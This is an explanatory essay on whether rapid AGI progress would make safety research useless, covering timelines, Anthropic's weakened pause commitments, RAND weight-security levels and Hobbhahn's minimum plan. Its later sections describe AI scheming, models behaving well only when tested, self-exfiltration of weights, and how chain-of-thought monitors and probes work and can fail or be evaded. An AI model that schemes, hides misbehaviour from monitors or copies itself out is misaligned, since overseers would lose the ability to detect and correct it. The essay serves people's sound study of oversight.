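# Would rapid progress toward AGI make existing safety research useless? The arguments over contingency planning

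## What it would mean for safety research to come too late

AI safety research is the study of how to build and run AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would match skilled people across most non-physical work. Researchers want to know how to make such a system safe before anyone builds one, but AGI may arrive first. If it does, some of the earlier research will still help and some will have been wasted. Contingency work is preparation for that case, and people in the field disagree about what it should include and how much effort it deserves.

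Definitions of AGI vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord instead uses the threshold of "transformative AI", which could take over the world if it were misaligned and which doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chooses it because plans that mature after that point are likely to be badly disrupted. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from below and rope themselves together for it, but they can't say exactly when they entered it. He thinks it is already debatable whether today's best systems are inside. The clear air above the cloud is superintelligence, meaning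 AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or another named milestone, will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The length of takeoff matters as much as the arrival date, because a slow takeoff would leave years for further safety work on systems that already exist. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will speed up the research that improves them, which would leave developers very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

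Safety research comes in several kinds. In alignment training, developers use examples and feedback to adjust a model until it pursues the aims they intend. The hard part is judging the work of a system that may know more than its judges. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Monitoring is a safeguard in case alignment training has failed. People or other AI systems watch what a model does, and often its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts), and step in when something looks wrong. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack. Theory is the search for mathematical or conceptual results about goal-directed systems in general, including ones nobody has built yet. Shah and colleagues write that theoretical approaches could give more robust guarantees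 but may not be ready in time, while empirical methods are ready sooner but imperfect. They chose what they call an "anytime" approach, which consists mostly of measures that developers could quickly add to current ways of building models.

### Four ways for research to become useless

Most obviously, safety research comes too late if it is unfinished when people need it. More money cannot always prevent this, because some steps must wait for others, however many people work on them. The calendar time this takes is called serial time. Six teams can run six experiments at once only if no experiment's design depends on another's result. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares deep research to building a skyscraper, where each storey's structure must be complete before builders start the next. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other he discussed,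 because the business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most. Where serial time is the obstacle, the remedies are to start early, shorten the chain of steps, or persuade AI developers to slow down.

Safety research can also be complete but concern the wrong kind of system. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, because it might address the wrong risk, or the right one in the wrong way. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, did not exist nine years before Ord's 2026 essay, so a safety method tailored to the leading systems of that time would have needed a good deal of luck to suit the present ones. The remedy is to wait until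 the danger is closer, and meanwhile to build up resources that can be used against any risk, such as trained people, money and political influence. This is nearly the opposite of the remedy for unfinished work. Researchers who cannot wait can test their assumptions on each new generation of models. Shah and colleagues rely on this, and it works only if capabilities do not jump far between one generation and the next.

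A third possibility is that the method is finished and correct but nobody adopts it. A company in a race may refuse any method that would delay it much. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagines a developer that expects AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his plan but will not accept more than three months' delay. In a comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), Nikola Jurkovic argues that if an AI company's leaders do not respect a line of research, the company's future AI workforce is unlikely to pursue it, and the earlier effort may be wasted. Starting earlier does little to prevent this. Adoption is more likely if the method takes little time or money to run, outsiders can follow the case for it, and the companies trust the researchers.

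Finally, AI could make existing safety research redundant by quickly redoing it. In a scenario Hobbhahn describes, the first AGI systems compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. At that rate, a six-year programme would take about three weeks. This may be too optimistic for work with many serial steps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some computations in experiments and training runs must wait for earlier ones. More AI researchers could therefore run more experiments at once, but they couldn't make any single experiment shorter. If redundancy is the worry, it still makes sense to postpone work that cheap AI labour will do well, such as the engineering-heavy projects Jurkovic suggests, and to spend human time on what must exist before AI takes over the research.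 One example is a way to tell whether an AI researcher is scheming, that is, hiding its aims from its overseers while pursuing them, because nobody could safely leave that work to the AI under suspicion.

These remedies conflict. Starting a long project today makes it more likely to be finished in time, but also more likely to study the wrong system. A monitoring tool built for one company's current model is quick to finish and easy to adopt, but the next change of design may make it obsolete. A general theory of goal-directed systems might remain useful after any change of design, but it takes very long to develop and few companies are waiting to use it. So "this research will come too late" is not an argument for doing something else until the speaker specifies which failure they mean.

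### Why the early end of the forecast sets the deadline

An AGI timeline should be a spread of probabilities over many years, and its median is the date by which AGI has an even chance of having arrived. If the forecast is sound, anyone who plans to be ready exactly at the median has an even chance of being late. Being late is also much worse than being early, because a safety method that is ready five years early may be slightly outdated, while one that is ready a year late may come after the disaster it was meant to prevent.

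Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, though his median is 2038. He compares a government that picks a convenient arrival date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. He doesn't think waiting for better evidence is an option either, since the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen.

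There is a second argument for attention to early dates, which has to do with who will be around to help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, observed that many people will have the chance to work on dangers that come late, but only those working now can do anything about dangers that come early. He compared the value of a little extra work on two problems: S, making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years, and L, making it safe if it does so 20 to 70 years out. His simpler model is

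value of S work ÷ value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is all the effort the problem will have received by its deadline. The last ratio is upside down because of an assumption about difficulty. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt reasoned, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so an extra unit of work is worth about 1/r. It counts for more where little other work will be done.

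Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the early problem came out about three times as valuable, although that problem was much less likely to arise. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, gave 0.66 and favoured the later problem. These results are fragile. Only five people estimated the last ratio, and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4 in place of 10, the first model gives 0.46 and also favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt concluded mainly that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. He also counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", which covers every timeline that people now call short. The argument from the harm of lateness is sturdier because it needs none of these estimates.

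Preparing for AGI to arrive early makes sense only if something would actually help in that case. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that a researcher who believes nothing can reduce the danger in the near term is better off working on bigger, slower projects, even if catastrophe will probably interrupt them. The plan as a whole therefore needs to be ready for early AGI, but not every project in it has to be short.

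### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a research programme starting today has six steps that must be done in sequence, each taking a year, so it needs six years of serial time. A forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving within three years, 25% in years three to six, 10% in years six to eight, and 50% after that. The chance that AGI arrives before the programme ends is therefore 15 + 25 = 40%. A planner who looks only at the median forecast of eight years would miss this risk because the programme would seem to have two years to spare.

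Doubling the staff makes no difference, because no step can start until the one before it is finished. If developers need another year to put the results into use, the chance that the research is in time falls from 60% to 55% (assuming the 10% for years six to eight is spread evenly). If AGI comes a year later than forecast and the research continues, the chance rises from 60% to about 68%.

If a finished programme scores 100 and an unfinished one scores nothing, a 60% chance of finishing in time gives the programme an expected value of 60, which is respectable for a single project. Ord reasons in the same way about writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. With a one-in-five chance of being too late, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. On the same forecast, a two-year project that scores only 40 when finished has a 90% chance of being in time,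 so its expected value is 36, well below the slow programme's. But the slow programme is poor as a complete plan, because in four cases out of ten it leaves nothing to use. Someone who runs both has at least the quick project's results in nine cases out of ten.

All this treats an unfinished programme as worthless. Suppose instead that once it is half done, after three years, it is worth 50:

| AGI arrives | Chance | State of the programme | Worth if only a finished programme counts | Worth if a half-finished one counts for 50 |
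|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 15% | Less than half done | 0 | 0 |
| In years 3 to 6 | 25% | At least half done | 0 | 50 |
| In years 6 to 8 | 10% | Finished | 100 | 100 |
| After 8 years | 50% | Finished | 100 | 100 |
| Expected worth | | | 60 | 72.5 |

The expected worth rises by a fifth, but the early part of the forecast changes more. In years three to six, the interrupted programme is now worth 50, compared with 40 for the finished quick project. Only the first three years still need to be covered separately.

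People disagree about how much an unfinished programme is worth. Vladimir_Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can guide future AI researchers, so that people would rely less on the AI's own judgment about what to work on. If that makes a half-finished programme worth 80, the expected worth in the example is also 80. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Vladimir_Nesov, thinks that short timelines make such research perhaps ten times less useful, and that a flawed agenda could do harm by entrenching bad ideas. If the half-finished programme is worth only 10, the expected worth is 62.5, slightly more than if it were worth nothing. The answer surely depends on the kind of research, since half of a set of evaluations can still be used, while a proof without its central step may be useless. Researchers can often start with the parts that would be useful on their own.

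### The dispute in December 2026

The question has become pressing because developers now see the shortage of time as a current problem. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants capabilities to grow more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". At the end of November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay adds little time for a research programme that needs six years.

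There are five positions on what to do. Pessimists hold that most current research would not be ready or would not apply. *Have we already lost?* (2026) collects reasons for thinking so, though it concludes that we have not. Hobbhahn advocates a minimum plan that uses existing methods and is ready for AGI within two or three years. Others, such as Vladimir_Nesov, expect automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers with little human help, to finish what people have begun. A fourth group puts buying time first, including Lifland, who believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes that the shortest timelines should get priority, because leverage also matters, meaning how much good a given effort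 does if a particular timeline turns out to be true.

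## The pessimistic case: most current research would not be ready or would not apply

Pessimists believe that if AGI arrived within a few years, most of today's safety research would be unfinished, would apply only to weaker systems, or would go unused. They can cite a plan for roughly this situation that many safety researchers shared in 2024, parts of which have failed. *Have we already lost?*, a three-part essay from April 2026, describes what happened. It is apparently by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC and used to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped to devise the plan's first step.

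### The plan of 2024

The plan began with gaining time. AI companies would promise in advance to stop building stronger models if their safeguards fell behind. A less popular option was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to use months of its lead on safety. Next, researchers would build AI that could perhaps double or triple the pace of research but was still weak enough to control, and get as much useful work out of it as possible. Finally, they would turn that work into the technical and policy solutions that superintelligence requires. According to the essay, this last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

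The plan's supporters assumed nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for a pause once the situation became truly dangerous. They thought people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. They also thought they could describe the remaining problems clearly enough to hand them to AI systems, even if those systems were reliable only on tasks with easily checked results.

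People who followed this plan already accepted a good part of the pessimists' case, since they didn't need the alignment methods of 2024 to work on superintelligence. The methods only had to work until AI could help find better ones, and if they failed sooner, a pause would give researchers more time. Without a pause or a long lead, researchers have to finish the work on the AI companies' schedule.

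The plan failed even though, according to the author, people put a great deal of effort into Anthropic, evaluations, practical methods for current models, and early interpretability work that AI might one day continue.

### Too little time

METR reported in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was growing exponentially, and over the following year that trend held or even sped up. *Have we already lost?*, written in April 2026, could not rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028. It also recounts that none of the more ambitious safety programmes had paid off in a big way. These included attempts to work out a neural network's mechanisms in full, the Alignment Research Center's mathematical work on getting models to reveal what they know, and designs for AI scientists that do not act as agents.

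Even a single experiment can take too long. In explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to study its models' biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy change at Anthropic and is not a pessimist. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the company's leaders see a reasonable probability of crossing its next major capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security over everything else so heavily that the effect would be similar.

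Two disappointing years are little evidence against the ambitious research, which was always likely to take longer. The 2024 plan required only that this research reach a state in which AI could take over the work.

### Methods that depend on human checking

Another objection is that current methods may not work on more capable models, and this objection would remain even if researchers had more time. Developers train and test today's models on tasks where people can tell good work from bad. Once people can no longer judge a model's work reliably, the same training rewards whatever looks good to them. Tests also become less informative if a model can recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Methods that have long worked on weaker models could therefore fail on the first model that nobody can check, and the developer might not notice.

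Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar warning. By the time AI can greatly accelerate the work of top research teams, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and they may also be good at deception. Assessors should then consider that much of the key evidence could be suspect. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling out that capability with confidence was already becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

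The same problem threatens the last step of the 2024 plan. If AI is most reliable where results are easy to check, it may help more with the engineering that makes models stronger than with determining whether a superintelligent system is safe.

But this shows only that current methods are unproven on stronger systems, where they might still work. The plan needed them to work only on the first systems that could speed up research, and people can probably still check much of what those systems do.

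### The promise to pause

Pessimists also doubt that companies in a race will use safety methods that put them at a serious disadvantage. The main test of this so far is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company sets out the safeguards it needs before its models reach particular levels of capability. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described how a developer would name the abilities that its current safeguards can't handle, test for early signs of them, and pause if the signs appeared before better safeguards were ready. The developer would also let outsiders verify that it was keeping these commitments.

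Suppose a model could talk an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. If users could still get the help, the developer would not deploy the model, even internally. If thieves could still get the weights, the developer would secure them as well as it could and develop no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

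METR hoped a conditional pause would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. It would also have dealt with the shortage of time. METR wrote that AI able to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research, might require major advances in basic science that would take a long and unpredictable time. A company could commit to pausing indefinitely until those advances were made, which would give safety research as long as it needed.

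METR did allow that a company might carry on if it believed that its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

### How the promise weakened

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its statement from the same period, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Have we already lost?* considers OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's the next best after Anthropic's, but much less strict. Many of the others never mention withdrawing a model, and xAI may already have broken its own framework, according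 to the same piece.

Anthropic's commitment changed as follows:

| Date | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models' capabilities outran the safeguards it could put in place | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Still whenever safeguards were inadequate | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
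| February 2026 | Only for highly capable models, if Anthropic has a significant lead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures | In other cases there is no commitment to pause |
| April 2026 | As in February | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |

Unclear thresholds were one reason for the February 2026 change. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and more than nine months later Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence of high risk. A company in that position will struggle to persuade its rivals or a government to stop. Later models would also need some safeguards that no single company could put in place.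 Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND calls the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible".

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

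Williams and Freund count another flaw in the old policy among Anthropic's justifications: the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic did sometimes change the rules as its models approached the thresholds. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it amended the corresponding security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Two weeks after its ruling on Claude Opus 4.6, it removed the threshold that the model had nearly reached. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

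Many people had believed the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees assuring him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

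Critics and defenders disagree about the promise but largely agree about the incentives. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, though he wants the company to answer for having made it. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely. The blogger expects Anthropic to release its models almost regardless of which safeguards are available, and has committed to admitting error if the company ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost. In a statement quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training by at least six weeks. That delay probably doesn't meet the blogger's condition, but it suggests that a company may sometimes wait even when no promise forces it to.

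Governments have not made up for the weakness of voluntary promises. In January 2025, *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) already argued that shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to office and other recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical ones too. *Have we already lost?* describes a US administration that openly opposes "AI safety", has fought or revoked measures the author had counted as progress, and has antagonised allies whose cooperation any international agreement would need.

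However, Anthropic believes that companies' voluntary policies helped to inform new rules in California, New York and the European Union. These rules require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

### Insufficient or useless?

METR expected voluntary policies to be insufficient, but it also expected good ones, if widely adopted, to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly. Both can be true, though pessimists sometimes treat the first as a reason to deny the second.

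One example is Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests, which are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. The filters make it harder for an amateur to get help with a biological weapon, but they do nothing about a superintelligent system with the wrong aims. Karnofsky is also unsure whether they were worth all the effort, and he worries that the policy's focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security work.

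Behind this lies a disagreement about how safety work pays off. Karnofsky rejects what he calls a "logistic success curve", on which disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become dramatically better than anyone is on track for. Such a curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d)))

where P is the chance of avoiding disaster, x is the amount of safety work, d is the difficulty of the problem and k is the steepness of the curve. A small extra unit of work raises P by about k × P × (1 − P). If P is 50%, that comes to 0.25k. If P is 1%, it is about 0.01k, or 25 times less. Someone who is sure that the chance is 1% can reasonably say that a little more work of the usual kind hardly matters.

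To call the work useless, a pessimist needs to be confident that the problem is very hard, not just think it more likely than not, and few people can be that confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard, with P at 1%, or easier, with P at 50%. The expected gain from the extra unit is then about 0.13k, roughly half of what it would be if the problem were certainly the easier one. The curve also leaves out smaller harms, which the same work may prevent.

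Safety work can also be worse than useless if it reassures people falsely. Many people who worried about extinction, thezvi argues, saw the conditional pause as a compromise that let Anthropic go ahead now because it would stop later if it had to. Habryka adds that the promise gave the company's staff social licence to work there. If so, a safety measure helped recruit people and build support for a race, and the pause that justified the race may never come. This objection applies most strongly to promises. A tool that catches misbehaving models still works even if its builders were falsely reassured, though it could also make a company overconfident.

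### Why the field may not have lost

One new reason for the hopeful conclusion of *Have we already lost?* is that ordinary trial-and-error alignment has worked on stronger models than some people expected. In April 2026 models were still poor at acting covertly unless prompted to. Chains of thought were still honest enough to be useful for monitoring in OpenAI's models, and plausibly in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, but many test results still seemed to hold in real use. The author had not seen any model coherently pursue its own goals or deliberately try to sabotage a company's work.

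One commenter doubted that this was good news. Under a forecast by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, serious scheming begins only in later, stronger systems, so both optimists and pessimists would predict good behaviour now. If models had started scheming earlier, Anthropic could have published the evidence and made a much more convincing case for slowing down. The author also concedes that the methods may stop working. Their success so far weakens the argument from human checking, because they kept working as models improved, but it can't refute that argument, which is about models whose work people can no longer check.

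The other new reason is that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI. In 2024 people widely believed that Anthropic trailed OpenAI and doubted that it could keep pace with much less computing power. By 2026 its best models matched OpenAI's, so the author finds it more plausible that a safety-minded company could gain a lead of six months to a year and use it. In its revised policy, Anthropic does promise delay in that case, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. But it has only drawn level with OpenAI, and it promises least when the race is close.

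Politics may be less hopeless than it looks from Washington. The US public is deeply sceptical of AI, mostly because of jobs and electricity use, and voters of both parties seem to want slower development of dangerous systems. The dangers are also more concrete now, which makes them easier to discuss. In April Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, whereas demonstrations of danger in 2024 had mostly been academic. Most of the government institutes and company safety teams that existed in 2024 have survived, and many have grown. A commenter warned that public scepticism could become a partisan cause, and that the AI policies ordinary voters want may do little to prevent extinction.

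### One group's plan

Another commenter objected to the essay's starting point, saying that it described "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and not the plan of the whole field. The commenter added that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had put much of its work into making sure people could pursue other plans.

One such plan, *The Narrow Path* (2024), aimed to stop AI from improving AI and to cap AI systems' general intelligence below the superhuman level. In *Note 1*, starship006 (2024) objected that its conditions were costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. Another, the campaign group ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, is based on the belief that most policymakers have never heard of the danger. The plan's originator, Alfour, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most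 AI policy organisations mistakenly treat persuasion as the main obstacle and so care too much about respectability.

The objection is partly fair, since the failure of voluntary promises is no evidence against a campaign for binding law that never relied on them. But a legal cap on AI needs governments to act, and slow government action was one reason the 2024 plan failed. The group behind that plan is also a substantial part of the field. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and regrets that the field hardly exists independently of the company. One commenter called this an exaggeration because there are many other safety organisations. Another thought outsiders still mattered in governance and public opinion, but found the claim plausible for technical work. According to a further comment, most of the behaviours worth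 studying don't appear in small models, so researchers without access to the largest ones are at a serious disadvantage.

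## The case for a minimum plan built from methods that already exist

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research accepts much of the pessimists' view. He assumes that companies keep racing, safety researchers make no major breakthrough and governments change little. He then asks what a developer could do with existing methods if it would accept a delay of at most three months. He compares his answer to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about seatbelts or airbags.

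Hobbhahn wrote it partly because he could find so few detailed public plans. In 2022, Karnofsky worked through a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one, and listed what companies should do. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, published a checklist in 2024. Hobbhahn found both insufficient for such high stakes, though he didn't think either was meant as a full plan.

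### What Hobbhahn takes for granted

Hobbhahn's key milestone is an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss of quality. His median date for it was 2027. Progress since 2019 had been faster than most people expected, and he saw no fundamental obstacle ahead. The companies expected similar dates, as did some former employees, who had less reason to exaggerate. Hobbhahn argued that anyone who thought the scenario at least 10% likely should want a plan for it, even if they did not share his median.

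With AGI two or three years away, he counted only on somewhat better versions of the tools of early 2025. He expected no major treaty and no major new laws in the US or Britain, though some voluntary commitments might become mandatory. He expected AGI to still be a language model with tools and a better memory, trained heavily with reinforcement learning. He left open whether people could still read and trust its chain of thought.

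His plan would also work only if company leaders used their first AGI for safety research and no war or foreign sabotage derailed the project. The plan does nothing to bring about these conditions.

### Two things that must go right

Hobbhahn's first condition is that the model's weights are secure by the time AI can replace a top researcher. If a thief copies them, or the model copies itself out of the company, nobody can ensure the copy runs with any safeguards. He also wants to stop anyone inside the company from secretly retraining the model, and to protect the research secrets that would let others build their own.

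The second condition is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, "isn't successfully scheming". A company can meet this condition if the AI has no hidden aims, or if its overseers notice them or stop the AI from acting on them. As in the 2024 plan, the company needs only one system that it can safely use to help make the next one safe.

In his scenario, one or a few projects, almost certainly American, reach this point under the protection of the US government and military. They keep their best model from the public and use it largely for safety research.

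### The security levels

"Secure" has a fairly precise meaning here. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Two-step login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside reviews |
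| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A network cut off from the outside world, top-secret handling; eight layers |

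Limiting outgoing data works because a large model's weights are so big. At ten megabytes a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in 28 hours. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take more than three years. Some of RAND's experts called this measure very useful, but others called it ineffective and harmful to normal work. They also disagreed more broadly about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

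This kind of limit does little to protect research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can give away an idea in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. RAND therefore proposes a separate set of five security levels for these secrets.

Hobbhahn asked for SL4 or higher because he thought a company probably could not meet all of SL5's requirements within two or three years. One commenter replied that a leading state that made stealing the model a top priority would then be likely to succeed. This is a serious gap because the plan gives a responsible project time to do safety research before using stronger systems, but a rival with a stolen copy need not wait.

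Higher security is slow to build. A non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading AI companies wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips with the right security features. It is written with a company close to fully automating AI research in mind, and Hobbhahn's first condition must be met at that same stage. Six months is twice the delay that his imagined developer would accept, although the developer might continue some development during the switch. The standard's defences would also help against a model trying to copy itself out, since defences against that overlap heavily with defences against states.

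In mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, one level below Hobbhahn's minimum. That April, unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. Anthropic already had some SL4-type measures, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data, though it enforced the data limits in the network and not yet in hardware. An earlier comparison of security plans, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and that Anthropic did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, even for AI that could fully automate AI research.

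### Monitoring the chain of thought

Hobbhahn's first layer holds the measures he considers indispensable. His top priority there is keeping the chain of thought legible, meaning that people can understand it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's real reasons. He would have developers accept up to twice the running cost in ordinary uses to achieve this, and up to five times when the stakes are high. He would also have them give low priority to designs such as Meta's COCONUT, in which the model reasons without writing its steps down in words.

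A developer can test for faithfulness by changing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably reached the answer some other way. Hobbhahn wanted hundreds of such tests because much of the rest of the plan depends on the result. Researchers have since found signs that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

If the chain of thought is trustworthy, monitoring becomes the main defence. While the model works, a smaller and faster model reads its reasoning and checks its actions, such as the commands it runs. The monitor looks for signs that the model is hiding a goal, trying to escape oversight or collecting access it doesn't need. It scores each step, and a score above a threshold triggers a block or a closer look. The reasoning helps because an action alone is often ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing up space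 or hiding evidence, and its chain of thought may show which.

A second kind of monitor, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity. At any moment that activity is a long list of numbers, *a*. From examples of good and bad behaviour, researchers work out a second list, *w*, that says how much each number should count. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and raises an alarm if

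*w · a > t*

where *t* is the threshold. This takes so little computing that, as Hobbhahn notes, a company could run thousands of probes at almost no extra cost. A commenter suggested a similar economy for monitors that read text. Some companies already use a small model to draft the large model's next words, and they could train the small one to flag suspicious passages as it goes.

The alarm threshold is hard to set because false alarms can far outnumber real ones when misbehavior is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Shah and colleagues propose having a cheap monitor pass its doubtful cases to a stronger one. If the stronger monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses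 99% of the false ones, people have to review about 180 cases, of which 81 are real, and the remaining 19 bad cases go undetected.

Shah and colleagues also describe two ways monitoring can fail. The monitor is itself an AI and might withhold reports about another AI. And if the developer trains the model to avoid setting off alarms, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

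Hobbhahn ranked monitoring high because it was cheap and, as far as he could tell, nobody had tried very hard to make it work. He wanted every AI company to have a full monitoring team, which would start with the AI agents working inside the company, where a failure could do the most damage. He also suggested searching 100 million real model responses for behaviour that resembles scheming.

Google DeepMind has since done something similar on a smaller scale. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The company said that in most of the flagged incidents, an agent had misunderstood its instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively, and had not deliberately acted against Google. This is mildly reassuring about the agents, but it is weaker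 evidence of how well the monitor would catch a model trying to avoid it.

### The rest of the first layer

If people can't read or trust a model's reasoning, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on AI control, which means restricting what the model can do in case it is scheming.

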